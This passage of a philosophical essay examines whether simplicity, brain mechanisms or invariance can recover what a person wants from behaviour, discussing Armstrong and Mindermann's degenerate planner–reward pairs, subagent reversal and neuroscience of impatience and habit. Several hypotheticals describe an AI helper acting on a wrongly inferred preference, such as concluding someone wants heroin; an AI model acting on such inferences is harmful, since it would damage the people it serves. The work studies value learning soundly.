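Theorem 1 relies on a planner that ignores its reward function. Such a planner may seem contrived. A preference for short models ruled out a thousand subagents with one decision each, so perhaps it would rule out contrived planners too.

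Take a simplified drinker who always refuses a drink by day and always accepts one in the evening. All five explanations in the table produce exactly this behaviour.

| Explanation | What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Never to drink | Does what he wants by day, takes any drink in the evening |
| Reasonable, reversed | To drink at all hours | Does the opposite of what he wants by day, takes any drink in the evening |
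| Indifferent | Nothing | Refuses by day and accepts in the evening, whatever he wants |
| Greedy | To do exactly what he does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Greedy, reversed | To do anything except what he does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The last three are the degenerate pairs. The first combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner with a reward function, R_π, that gives 1 to the action the policy would choose and 0 to all others.

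The final pair negates both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R gives p(R), because the two minus signs cancel.

Nobody would accept these three as accounts of what the man wants. A helper who believed the indifferent account would think nothing was worth doing for him, and one who believed the greedy account would think his habits were already perfect. A helper who believed the reversed greedy account would try to be kind by giving him wine at breakfast and locking it away at dinner.

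### How short the degenerate pairs are

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a thing. K(π) is the complexity of the policy, and K(p, R) is that of a pair. They consider programming languages in which a few basic operations have short programs, of at most c bits each: applying a planner to a reward function, reversing a pair, and building any one of the three degenerate pairs from a program for the policy. This is a mild requirement. For instance, to calculate R_π for an action, a program only has to run the policy on the situation and return 1 if the result matches the action.

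Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair in one more operation, so

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + 2c.

By Proposition 7, the degenerate pairs are within 2c bits of the shortest compatible pair. If a person's policy takes ten million bits to describe and c is 1,000, no compatible pair of planner and reward function can be more than 2,000 bits shorter than the degenerate pair "he wants to do exactly what he does".

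Proposition 8 concerns the reasonable pair, which matches our ordinary ideas of what the person wants and where the person goes wrong. Reversing the pair takes at most c bits, and reversing it again restores the original, so the description lengths of the pair and its reverse differ by at most c bits. Simplicity therefore gives us very little basis for choosing between the view that a man wants to be sober and the view that he wants to be drunk but does the opposite of what he wants until evening.

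Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9), but neither proposition shows this.

### Do wants and biases contain more information than behaviour?

Their main reason for the conjecture is that the reasonable pair tells us something that the policy does not, namely which of the person's actions are mistakes. An earlier version of the paper measures this with a function B. In each situation *s*, it compares the reward for what the person does with the highest reward immediately available:

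B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max over a of R(s, a)

If the simplified drinker wants never to drink, with a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for accepting, B is 0 by day and −1 in the evening. B is 0 everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and −1 everywhere for the reversed greedy pair. Each of these functions is very short to write down.

For a real person, a reasonable B would be very complicated. It would have to treat paying more for chocolate after hearing a large number as a mistake, but not paying more because the chocolate tastes better. It would also be nonzero whenever a person accepted a small loss now for a larger gain later, because B takes only immediate rewards into account.

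A program for the reasonable pair can generate both the policy and B, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates both. If describing B takes 500,000 bits even given the policy, the reasonable pair is roughly 500,000 bits longer than the degenerate pairs, and a search for the shortest pair will not choose it.

The earlier version made this a theorem by assuming that B takes more than 5C additional bits, where C is a constant that plays much the same role as c. The reviewer who had mentioned Everitt objected that the assumption was strong, that the paper did not justify it, and that C might be large. Armstrong and Mindermann later convinced this reviewer by explaining why B should be complex. They still call the claim a conjecture in the final version, which seems right, because a theorem that assumes B is complex assumes most of what was in dispute.

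Armstrong gives a shorter form of the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. Human biases and preferences together contain more information than human behaviour, so deducing them from behaviour requires adding information. A commenter doubted this, since behaviour also contains much information unrelated to preferences. The reply was that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

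The reply assumes the conjecture again. The policy contains more than enough bits to include the biases in some form, and a short program might be able to extract them. Armstrong accepts that this is possible, but takes the failure to find such a program as evidence that none exists. I would give this evidence little weight on its own, since nobody has a program for a human policy from which to extract the biases.

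### Reversing some of the subagents

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person as one planner with one reward function. The following extension to subagents is not in their paper, but it needs only their reversal. Suppose a person has *k* subagents, each with its own planner and reward function, and an aggregation rule G that combines the actions they would choose:

π = G(p₁(R₁), p₂(R₂), …, p_k(R_k))

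If we reverse one subagent, it still chooses the same actions, so G has the same inputs and the person behaves as before. We can reverse any subset of the *k* subagents, so one decomposition gives 2^*k* decompositions with identical predictions. These are all different as long as no reward function is zero everywhere. Stating which subagents to reverse takes at most *k* bits, and defining reversal takes about c more.

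A smoker with five parts therefore has 32 decompositions whose lengths differ by little more than c + 5 bits. If one of the original parts wanted to quit, then in 16 of the 32 decompositions that part wants to smoke and turns down cigarettes by mistake.

Some further requirements would exclude most of these. If the five parts originally shared one planner and we require that they still do, we must reverse all of them or none, which leaves two decompositions. Something similar happens when the aggregation rule depends directly on what the members want. The pizza committee blocks any change that a member objects to. If we reverse the pepperoni member, the committee has to block the changes that this member now welcomes, and a rule that treats all members alike can't do this for only one of them. But reversing everyone at once still meets these requirements, and then every part of the person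 wants the opposite of what we thought.

The shortest program for a person might contain no subagents. A table with a rate for each part of the day was enough to describe the drinker's record. The shortest program for a whole person might be similar but much larger, turning situations into actions without any component we could call a want. We could still add subagents to it, but the ones that added the least length would be degenerate. For example, a subagent with no wants could follow the program's policy by day, and in the evening a greedy subagent could want whatever the policy prescribes.

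Armstrong and Mindermann use a split of this kind to argue against requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. The requirement excludes the three degenerate pairs, which put nearly all the complexity on one side. But using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest gets around it, because the complexity can then be divided between the two sides in any proportion. Limiting the complexity of only one side is no better, since the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner.

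### Would the argument also defeat physics?

Critics of the paper have replied that its argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions, much as a planner applied to a reward function explains a policy. Physics has degenerate pairs too. The initial conditions could be empty and the laws a complete list of everything that happens, or the initial conditions could be that list and the laws could do nothing. Both pairs are only a few bits longer than the shortest program for the history of the universe. If this were enough to show that simplicity can't find the right pair, simplicity couldn't find the laws of physics either, and most philosophers of science would not accept that.

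The critics also argue that the reasonable pair, a real planner with a real reward function, may itself be the shortest way to generate the policy. Every degenerate pair has to include some program for the policy. If the shortest such program runs the reasonable pair, each degenerate pair would contain it plus a wrapper and so be slightly longer. A search in order of length would then reach the reasonable pair first, which Proposition 7 permits.

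I think the critics are right that Conjecture 9 remains open. The reasonable pair is very complicated, but that does not settle the conjecture, because the policy may be just as complicated. The failure of psychologists and economists to write the pair down does not settle it either, since physicists have not finished writing down the laws of physics.

The comparison with physics is less convincing. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from general relativity. This does no harm, because we could make the same predictions with either theory, and the difference would matter only to someone who cared about angels.

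The difference between two theories of a person's preferences matters as soon as anyone acts on them. A commenter on the same post gives the example of an AI system trying to help someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. The system might conclude that the person would rather not drink coffee and does so because of some limitation, or that the person really wants heroin, since people who try it usually want more, and has been mistaken in not trying it. Both theories can predict the same behaviour, but the second is much more dangerous to act on.

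The critics reply that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, and that this, unlike prediction alone, requires the right division into laws and initial conditions. Suppose we ask whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if someone had posted the launch codes on the internet. If the initial conditions are empty and the laws just list what happened, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, and we would wrongly conclude that posting the codes is safe.

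Physicists can check such answers by applying the same laws to many different starting points, since every experiment sets up a new one, and a list of past events doesn't predict the next experiment. A helper can't check answers about the drinker this way, because the helper sees his planner work on only one reward function, his own. His full policy already covers what he would do if wine cost more or if his friends stopped drinking. The helper most needs to know what he would do if he made no mistakes, but the policy doesn't cover this, and no experiment that only changes his circumstances will add it.

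Armstrong says that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that simplicity would then favor pairs almost as degenerate. If we ban reward functions that are zero everywhere, for example, the next candidate might be one that rewards only blinking on the first of March. We could keep banning such pairs, but by the time we finished we would have more or less specified the right pair by hand.

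How much information we would have to add depends on how many programs generate the policy and are at least as short as the one we want. If there are a million, about 20 bits are enough to pick out the right one, but we can't get those bits from the behaviour.

### The conspicuous donor

The critics also give an example in which simplicity does seem to show what someone wants. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, makes sure that people see him give, and chooses charities that achieve almost nothing. We could suppose that he really wants the poor to be better off and explain each of these facts by a separate weakness or error. Or we could suppose that he wants his friends, and himself, to believe that he cares. Both explanations fit, but the second is much simpler, and most people would take that as a good reason to believe it.

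I find this persuasive for the donor, but it works because we have already limited which planners we consider. Both explanations describe a man who is reasonably good at getting what he wants, apart from a few lapses. If we allow perverse planners, a third explanation is that the donor hates to be admired and always does what he hates, and describing this takes only one more minus sign.

Preferring the simplest explanation can go wrong even with ordinary planners. Suppose a smoker says that she wants to quit, throws her cigarettes away at night and buys more in the morning. If we take her at her word, we have to assume both that she wants to quit and that some weakness stops her. We may not need the weakness if we assume instead that she wants to smoke and wants people to see her trying to stop. A friend who accepts this shorter explanation will stop trying to help her quit. It is probably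 true of some smokers, but many have struggled for years to stop, and it would be cruel to believe it about them.

### Counting running time as well as length

Length may be the wrong measure of simplicity for a brain, which has limited time to make each decision. A very short program can take an extremely long time to run. It might, for example, simulate a simple universe until some creature there happened to write out the drinker's policy, and then copy it. If that were the shortest program for the policy, the shortest explanation would not be the reasonable pair or anything else that resembles a mind.

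A speed prior avoids such programs by penalising running time as well as length. Armstrong and Mindermann examine two versions, which add either the logarithm of the running time or the running time itself to the length. The greedy pair appears slow, because finding the best of 1,000 actions means running the policy 1,000 times, once to calculate the reward of each. This adds only about 10 bits to the penalty with the logarithm, but could add far more with the full running time.

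They remove the delay by letting the planner read the program for the reward function. The planner can then detect that this program only compares each action with the policy, so it can run the policy once and copy the output. The same method works for the reversed greedy pair. The indifferent planner doesn't need it, since it never uses its reward function. All three are then almost as fast as the policy itself, so a speed prior ranks them nearly as high as before.

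But the critics can again reply that the reasonable pair comes first if a real planner and a real reward function are both the shortest and the fastest way to produce the behaviour. Brains need to be fast, which makes this a little more believable to me, though it is still a guess about how brains work, and nothing in the policy confirms it.

### The choice of programming language

Suppose that the critics are right and the reasonable pair is the shortest. It is then at most 2c bits shorter than the degenerate pairs and at most c bits shorter than its own reversal. A simplicity prior usually halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one, even though 20 bits is tiny beside ten million. One pair can therefore be nearly as short as another and still be far less probable, so Propositions 7 and 8 do not by themselves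 show that a simplicity prior would choose badly.

However, these odds come entirely from the prior. Under Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they gave it different probabilities. Two pairs that are compatible with the same policy give every choice the same probability, so watching the drinker for fifty years would leave odds of a million to one unchanged.

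The prior also depends on the programming language. As with the choice of a two-part code, enough data can outweigh this dependence when the models make different predictions. But data can't outweigh it when two pairs make the same predictions. If one pair leads by 20 bits in one language and trails by 20 bits in another, more data won't change either gap.

Whether a minus sign makes a description longer also depends on the language. Engineers often minimise a cost function instead of maximising a reward function. In a language designed for this, "minimise" is the basic instruction and "maximise" takes a few extra bits. The shortest pair for an ordinary, sensible person might then have a planner that minimises and a "reward function" that is highest when things are going badly for them. A helper who tried to maximise this function would do the person a great deal of harm.

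The choice of language can matter far more than this. Armstrong says that the reasonable pair feels simple to us because we have a theory of mind, the ability to see other people as having wants and making mistakes. But a theory of mind is very hard to specify in code, as is often true of things people do without effort. Suppose specifying one takes 100,000 bits in an ordinary programming language, while another language has it as a built-in instruction that a program can call with 10 bits. The degenerate pairs might be far simpler than the reasonable pair in the first language but more complex in the second.

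Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the reasonable pair is exceptionally short in some languages. We can't tell from the drinker's behaviour whether to use one of those languages. If we choose one because it gives believable answers about what people want, we are relying on our own judgment of what is believable, which is what Armstrong calls a normative assumption.

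## Choosing by causal mechanism inside the brain

The drinker refuses wine by day and accepts it in the evening. These choices don't show whether he is one agent or two, but the process in his brain that produces them might. That process could involve two mechanisms that take turns, or only one. On the mechanistic criterion, a subagent is real if it corresponds to a component of the brain with its own workings, and the right decomposition is the one whose parts match those components.

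This criterion can distinguish between decompositions that no record of choices can tell apart. Both pairs of subagents that reproduced the first smoker's choices include one that mostly wants cigarettes. The other subagent mostly wants gum in the first pair and mostly wants nothing in the second.

Suppose a drug switches off the cigarette-loving part and leaves its partner in full control. The smoker will now take gum 56 per cent of the time if the first pair is right, or nothing 60 per cent of the time if the second is right. These figures depend on the aggregation rule. If the partner kept its old weight of one half, they would fall to about 44 and 46 per cent, but the two pairs would still predict different behaviour.

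No such drug exists, and the smoker's brain may contain neither pair. To apply the criterion, we need to know what counts as a component and what evidence would show that the brain has one.

### Strong links within parts and weak links between them

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, explained components with the example of a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room will be about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms may differ in temperature for days.

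Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable, because the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, but over a long time it depends on their aggregate behavior. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change.

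The table applies this to four imaginary components of the smoker's brain. Each number is the rate per hour at which one component's activity pulls another's towards its own level.

| | Craving | Response to cigarettes in view | Planning | Memory of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | – | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Response to cigarettes in view | 0.80 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Planning | 0.02 | 0.02 | – | 0.30 |
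| Memory of warnings | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | – |

A difference in activity between craving and the response to cigarettes halves in about 25 minutes, and one between planning and memory in about 65 minutes. But a difference between the average levels of the two pairs takes almost nine hours to halve, so for most of an evening we can treat the smoker as having two parts, one concerned with cigarettes and the other with the future.

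To get this answer, we have to decide which couplings are weak enough to count as links between parts. If we draw the line at 0.1, there are two parts. At 0.5, planning and memory separate, which makes three. At 0.01, all four components form one part. The choice is related to the timescale we care about. A pharmacologist studying the next ten minutes has reason to keep all four components apart, while a doctor following the smoker for a year might treat them as one.

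The choice of threshold matters less when there is a large gap in the couplings. Any threshold between 0.02 and 0.30 gives two parts here, so choosing 0.1 doesn't affect the result. But if the couplings in a real brain were spread evenly between 0.02 and 0.80, a slightly different threshold could change the number of parts. Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, although they are a tiny fraction of all possible systems. That is a reason to look for such gaps in the brain, but it doesn't show that they lie between the parts people name when they talk about inner conflict.

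### Changing one component and leaving the others alone

Two components can also be active together because a third drives both. A barometer reading falls before a storm, for example, because low air pressure causes both. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, therefore defines components by what happens when we intervene. Intervening on the barometer means changing its reading without changing the air pressure or anything else that affects the weather. If we set the dial at random, its reading no longer correlates with storms, which shows that the barometer does not cause them.

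Woodward then requires the components of a mechanism to be modular, meaning that it must be possible in principle to change how one component works without changing how the others work. His example is a block sliding down a slope under gravity and friction. Greasing the slope changes the friction but not the pull of gravity. Moving the slope to a place with weaker gravity reduces the force that presses the block against the surface, and therefore the friction. But the rule relating friction to that force stays the same, so gravity and friction still count as separate components.

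The same distinction matters for the smoker. A drug that weakens his craving may well affect his planning, since he no longer has to plan around an urge every half hour. Craving and planning could still be separate components, because planning may be following its old rule with a new input. If the drug also makes him care less about next year, and every other way of weakening the craving does the same, we have probably drawn the boundary between them in the wrong place.

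Molecular biologists have passed this test in bacteria. *E. coli* makes certain enzymes only when the sugar lactose is present, because a protein otherwise blocks the genes for them. Mutant bacteria that cannot make the blocking protein produce the enzymes whether or not lactose is present. The mutation removes one component without changing how the enzyme genes work. Woodward thinks psychologists rarely have evidence like this for the boxes in their diagrams of the mind, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that the diagrams describe real mechanisms. The same doubt applies to an "inner critic" or an "inner child".

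A brain could fail Woodward's test and still have parts. Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that a system can have causes without being modular. Living things often compensate for damage. If one region of the brain takes over the work of another after a stroke, the stroke has changed how the surviving region operates, and the two regions fail the test even though they did different jobs before. Similarly, an experimenter who removes the component that produces craving might find that another component has started to produce it.

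### Causes that are not reasons

The philosopher Donald Davidson placed the boundaries inside a mind by asking how its beliefs and desires make sense of one another. In an example he took from Freud, a man walking in a park picks up a branch that might trip someone and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, he realises that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge. In Davidson's version, the man judges that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the time and trouble, but he goes back anyway.

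His wish to remove the danger gives him a reason to return, though one he has already judged too weak. The wish also causes him to ignore his own principle that he should do whatever he judges best, but it is not a reason to ignore it, because the danger from a branch does not count against the principle.

Davidson observed that one person's mental state often causes another person's without being a reason for it. If you grow a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into your garden, your wish causes the neighbour to want to see the flower, but it is not the neighbour's reason for wanting to. He proposed that this can also happen within one person, and that a boundary lies wherever it does.

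This criterion divides a person into fewer parts than Plato's argument from conflict does. When a smoker wants a cigarette, also wants to be healthy, and decides that tonight the cigarette is worth it, his desires compete within one part. He is divided only if he lights the cigarette while judging that he shouldn't.

John Heil objected that we can explain such cases without dividing anyone. For example, a teacher insults a student against his better judgement because his desire to do so is stronger than the importance he gives it. Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, replies that this explains what caused the insult but not what was puzzling about it. On Amen's reading, the teacher's intention contradicts his own principle of acting on his best judgement, and we can't make sense of an undivided mind that holds an open contradiction. If we put the principle and the intention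 in different parts of the mind, we can treat each part as consistent.

The reply works only for someone who agrees that a single mind can't hold the contradiction. If people sometimes just fail to apply a principle they accept, Heil's explanation seems sufficient. Amen claims to show that Heil's alternative fails, but doesn't claim a full proof that division is necessary.

Even if Davidson was right, his boundaries need not coincide with a weak link in a matrix or with a removable component of the brain. Amen describes the division as a metaphor that helps us interpret people, and Davidson allowed the parts to overlap, so that one belief can belong to both.

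Davidson's test also requires us to know which causes are good reasons. This is similar to knowing which of a person's actions are mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann doubted we could learn from behaviour. Brain recordings might show that the wish caused the man to turn back, but not that it was a bad reason to ignore his judgement.

### Is impatience a separate part?

Many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but would take $11 in a year and a day over $10 in a year. Economists often describe this with two numbers, β and δ, each between 0 and 1. A reward worth *u* is worth *u* if it comes at once, and after a delay *t* it is worth

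β × δᵗ × u

β reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate, and δ discounts each week of delay at the same rate. If β is 0.7 and δ is 0.99 per week, $25 in two weeks is worth $17.15 now, so the person prefers $20 today. If both payments come four weeks later, the $25 is worth $16.48 now and the $20 is worth $13.45, so the person prefers to wait for the $25.

One could see two subagents here, an impatient one responsible for β and a patient one responsible for δ. McClure and co-authors tested this idea in 2004 by scanning the brains of 14 people as they chose between a smaller payment and a larger one that came at least two weeks later. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes this as the first brain-imaging study of choices over time. The payments ranged from $5 to $40 and came between the day of the experiment and six weeks afterwards. At the end, each participant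 received the money from one of their choices, picked at random.

Several regions were more active when one of the payments was available that day, including parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active regardless of the delays, and were more active for difficult choices, which took 3.95 seconds on average, than for easy ones, which took 3.42.

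When people could be paid that day but chose the later payment, the "patient" areas were more active than the "impatient" ones. When they chose the earlier payment, both sets of areas were about equally active. The researchers concluded that separate systems compete to control such choices. McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007), in *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, extended the result to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks. *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It* also reports more activity in the ventral striatum and neighbouring reward areas when people were choosing for themselves and could be paid that day.

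Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher interpreted these regions differently in 2007. They used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued a delayed payment, then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with this value. *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation* summarises their study of ten people as suggesting that the brain explicitly represents the subjective value of possible rewards. If the supposedly impatient regions also track the value of delayed rewards, they may be active for immediate rewards simply because people value those rewards more.

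McClure and co-authors had considered this explanation. They estimated the value of each option using a constant discount rate of 7.5 per cent a week, removed its effect from their data, and found that the regions still responded more to immediate rewards. But a constant rate leaves out the extra value placed on immediate rewards, which they were trying to explain.

For the person in the example above, $20 in two weeks is worth about $13.70, but the constant rate puts it at about $17.10. Both methods put $20 today at $20. A single system that tracked what the money was worth to this person would therefore be less active for the delayed payment than the control predicts. The difference of about $3.40 would look like a special response to immediacy, so the control does not rule out a single value signal.

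Later studies mostly fit the single signal better. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* found that activity in the striatum followed the difference in discounted value between two options. In *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity*, the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later reward. No region was significantly more active when they chose the smaller, sooner one. The researchers suggest that these adolescents, who generally preferred not to wait, waited only when the later reward was worth a lot to them. An impatient subagent in the nucleus accumbens should have produced the opposite pattern.

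*Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* combined many experiments and compared the regions active in impulsive choices with the regions whose activity tracks subjective value. The two networks largely overlapped, sharing the ventral striatum on both sides, part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Only the frontal pole was specific to impulsive choices. The analysis found no region that was consistently active across experiments for patient choices, which makes it harder to identify a patient subagent with a particular part of the brain.

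A person with more than one part could still produce a single value signal. If two subagents fed into a region elsewhere that represented the average utility in a logarithmic pool, that region would look like a single value system. Two intermixed groups of neurons could also look like one region, since a scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point. Kable and Glimcher's result is therefore stronger evidence against an impatient part in the striatum than against an impatient part anywhere in the brain.

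Scans can't separate these possibilities well, because they show what is active during a choice and not what would happen without that activity. Brain stimulation comes closer to Woodward's test. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* reports that stimulating a region towards the back of the brain altered how people discounted delayed rewards. The researchers think this region helps people concentrate on their own future, and they report that its interaction with the striatum affects the value signals there. On this account, the region helps people wait by influencing a common valuation, so it is an ability the person uses and we don't need to give it a wish to wait.

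### Habit and planning

Experiments on rats have produced stronger evidence for separate components, because experimenters can damage one region at a time. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. Then they devalue the food, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. They then give the rat the lever again but no food, so that it can't learn anything new about the result of pressing.

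A rat that now presses less is taking the food's value into account, while one that presses as much as before is acting from habit. Rats usually respond to the food's value after a little training, but often act from habit after a lot. Damage to the dorsomedial part of the striatum can make even briefly trained rats press for food they no longer want. After damage to the neighboring dorsolateral part, rats can remain sensitive to the food's value even after long training.

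This is close to what Woodward asks for. Damage to either region can impair one way of controlling the lever while leaving the other intact. If a person's habits and plans depend on similarly separate regions, that is a good reason to distinguish them in any account of how the person works.

But it is hard to call both components subagents. Experimenters classify an action as a habit if it persists after its outcome loses value. A habitual rat keeps pressing the lever after it has stopped wanting the food, so it isn't pressing because it wants the food. By the agent-or-device test, the component that produces the habit is a device that reacts to the lever, so the best evidence for separate components supports only one subagent, the component that pursues goals.

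Researchers use the two-step task to look for the same division in healthy people. The player first chooses between two pictures, A and B. Picture A usually leads to a blue screen and occasionally to a red one, and B does the reverse. On that screen, the player chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning on each screen change slowly during the game.

A player's next choice is revealing when A leads to the red screen, its less likely result, and the player wins. A player who repeats rewarded choices will choose A again. One who plans ahead will switch to B, which is more likely to lead to the red screen. People's choices typically fall between these patterns, and researchers often interpret the mixture as reflecting the relative weights of a habit system and a planning system.

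A single planner with a mistaken view of the game can produce the same mixture. Suppose a player thinks the routes sometimes swap, so that a surprising red screen after A means A now leads to red. After a win, this player will plan to return to the red screen and choose A to get there. This choice is classified as habit in the analysis. Clearer instructions can remove much of the apparent habit, as we would expect if some of it came from misunderstanding the game.

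Conversely, someone who has played for long enough might acquire the habit of choosing B after any win on the red screen, and would look like a planner without planning. The weights estimated from the task therefore summarise behaviour, and we can't assume that two components of the brain have those weights. Like the drinker's two rates, they don't show how many subagents there are. The evidence from brain-damaged rats is harder to dismiss because the experimenters changed the mechanism itself.

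### Wiring without labels

Even complete knowledge of the mechanism might not show what a person wants. Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge includes only the agent's full policy. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the policy, including its modules and the connections between them. Structured white-box knowledge also includes what each module does, for example that one holds beliefs, another holds preferences and a third selects actions.

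Many algorithms produce the same policy, so observing a person's behavior isn't enough to identify the algorithm behind it. Neuroscientists can hope to identify it by examining the brain. But the same wiring can be labelled in many ways, and examining the brain doesn't settle which labels are right, because neurons don't come labelled "belief" or "preference".

Armstrong illustrates this with an agent whose observations go to two modules, which both send signals to an action selector. We can label either module "beliefs" and the other "preferences" without changing the wiring diagram. We can also redraw the boundaries so that the action selector contains almost the whole agent, and "beliefs" and "preferences" are two wires leading into it. This is nearly the indifferent explanation of the drinker, in which he wants nothing.

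Armstrong adds that this degenerate labelling is simpler than a sensible one, since nobody has to specify where the three modules begin and end. A commenter disagreed because dividing a program into reusable modules often makes it shorter. In a description of a hockey game, for instance, it helps to separate what each team is trying to do from how it plays, because the teams change ends after the first period. Armstrong replied that the modules that shorten a description most aren't necessarily the ones that separate preferences from everything else.

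Woodward's test doesn't exclude the degenerate labels either. Cutting a wire changes one thing and leaves the rest of the agent working as before, so a wire can count as a module. To rule out calling the wire a preference, we need to know more about preferences.

One of Armstrong's suggestions is that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs. This would help with many cases, but a person may believe for sixty years that Paris is the capital of France and want three different things for dinner in one afternoon. We could refine the rule to handle this exception and others, but we would be relying on our ordinary understanding of people, which we would not have got from the brain's wiring.

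Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic difficulty. The labels assume that some module exists for the word "preferences" to apply to. Instead, an agent might have internal settings *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with

preferences = f(a, b, c, d)

where nothing in the agent ever calculates f. Only an onlooker does. The drinker's brain might contain a rate at which stress builds up during the day, a rate at which company relieves it, a sensitivity to the smell of wine and a memory for hangovers. From these we could work out that he "wants to relax in the evening", although no component represents relaxing or wanting to relax.

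If he is like this, searching his brain for the part that wants to relax will fail. The four settings may still be real components, and a doctor might be able to change each separately, but none of them is a subagent. We could save the criterion by looking for components that f depends on, but then almost anything could count, including his sense of smell.

One reply to Byrnes was that f is itself a model in the onlookers' heads. Every account of a mechanism is a model, but some models of the drinker describe processes in his brain and others only summarise the effects of those processes. If f is a summary, onlookers can choose a different one. Two friends could agree about every neuron in his brain, yet one might conclude that he wants to relax and the other that he wants company and puts up with the wine.

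Byrnes also pointed out that one can write a program that calculates "preferences", deletes the result and then acts as before. If we accepted any program with the right behaviour, we could insert preferences wherever we liked. The mechanistic criterion does help here. Intervening on the deleted result would not change what the agent does, so that result is not a component of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

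### Components that want nothing, and wants that share a component

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is a fairly distinct structure with its own repeating circuits. Damage to it commonly makes people's movements clumsy but leaves most of their aims unchanged. It is an excellent candidate for a module by the standards of neuroscience, but nobody would say that it wants anything or count it as a subagent.

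Even if we required a component to have a goal as well as its own workings, the cerebellum might still qualify as an agent. "Keep movements accurate" describes much of what it does, and is probably shorter than a list of its responses. That would be enough if a short description in terms of goals makes something an agent, as it did for the triangle and its balloons.

An epileptic focus is a small area of the brain in which seizures begin. Surgeons can sometimes remove it and stop the seizures while leaving the patient's other abilities much as they were. A successful operation is better evidence that the focus is a separable cause of the seizures than most psychologists have for any part of the mind. Its separateness matters only because it makes the operation possible, and the patient has no reason to treat the focus as having preferences.

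If a drug could remove a smoker's craving without dulling his pleasure in food or changing his plans for next year, that would be useful to a doctor because it would show that the craving can be treated. It would not show whether the craving deserves some weight in his life or whether he would be better off without it. Being a separable cause of behaviour is not enough to give something a claim on us, since an epileptic focus is also a separable cause and has no such claim.

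The criterion can also miss distinctions that people care about. A woman who wants to finish her novel and spend more time with her daughter may feel torn every evening, and might describe herself as part writer and part mother. If the studies of value are right, her brain may compare the two options using the same regions of the striatum and prefrontal cortex. Damage to those regions could weaken both aims.

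On the mechanistic criterion, she might then have one part where she had counted two. We might find finer differences further back in the causal chain, since her memories of the daughter and of the novel presumably involve partly different cells. But so do her memories of any two chapters. If we lower the threshold enough to separate the writer from the mother, we may also get a separate part for chapter six.

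## Choosing the parts that stay the same under intervention

If the woman who is torn between her novel and her daughter sees her daughter leave for a month with a grandmother, she might write every evening, or she might stop writing and ring her daughter instead. We could learn something about her from which she does. This suggests that we should prefer the decomposition whose subagents keep the same goals when the person's circumstances, incentives or choice of words change. These interventions change the person's situation, whereas the lesions that separated habit from planning in rats changed the brain.

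Only a subagent's goals have to stay the same under intervention. A thirsty man goes to the tap, and if the tap is broken he goes to the shop, because he still wants a drink. The rats' habits showed the reverse, since their behaviour stayed the same without a constant goal.

### Invariance

In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) calls a generalisation invariant if it remains stable under certain sorts of changes, and argues that explanations must rest on such generalisations. Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalisation can be invariant even if it holds under only a limited range of changes.

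A model can fit past behaviour well without being invariant under intervention. Suppose a drinker has always spent his evenings with friends and his days without them. "He accepts 70 per cent of drinks in the evening and 10 per cent during the day" then fits his record as well as "he accepts 70 per cent of drinks in company and 10 per cent alone". If his friends start visiting at noon, the first model predicts that he will accept 10 per cent of their drinks and the second predicts 70 per cent. Economists face the same difficulty in predicting the effect of a new tax, because how much wine people bought in the past may have depended on their expecting the old price.

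Invariance can also distinguish between the two pairs of subagents that reproduced the first smoker's choices. Suppose a bad week at work raises the weight of the cigarette-loving subagent in each pair from a half to three quarters and changes nothing else.

| | Cigarette | Gum | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bad week | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
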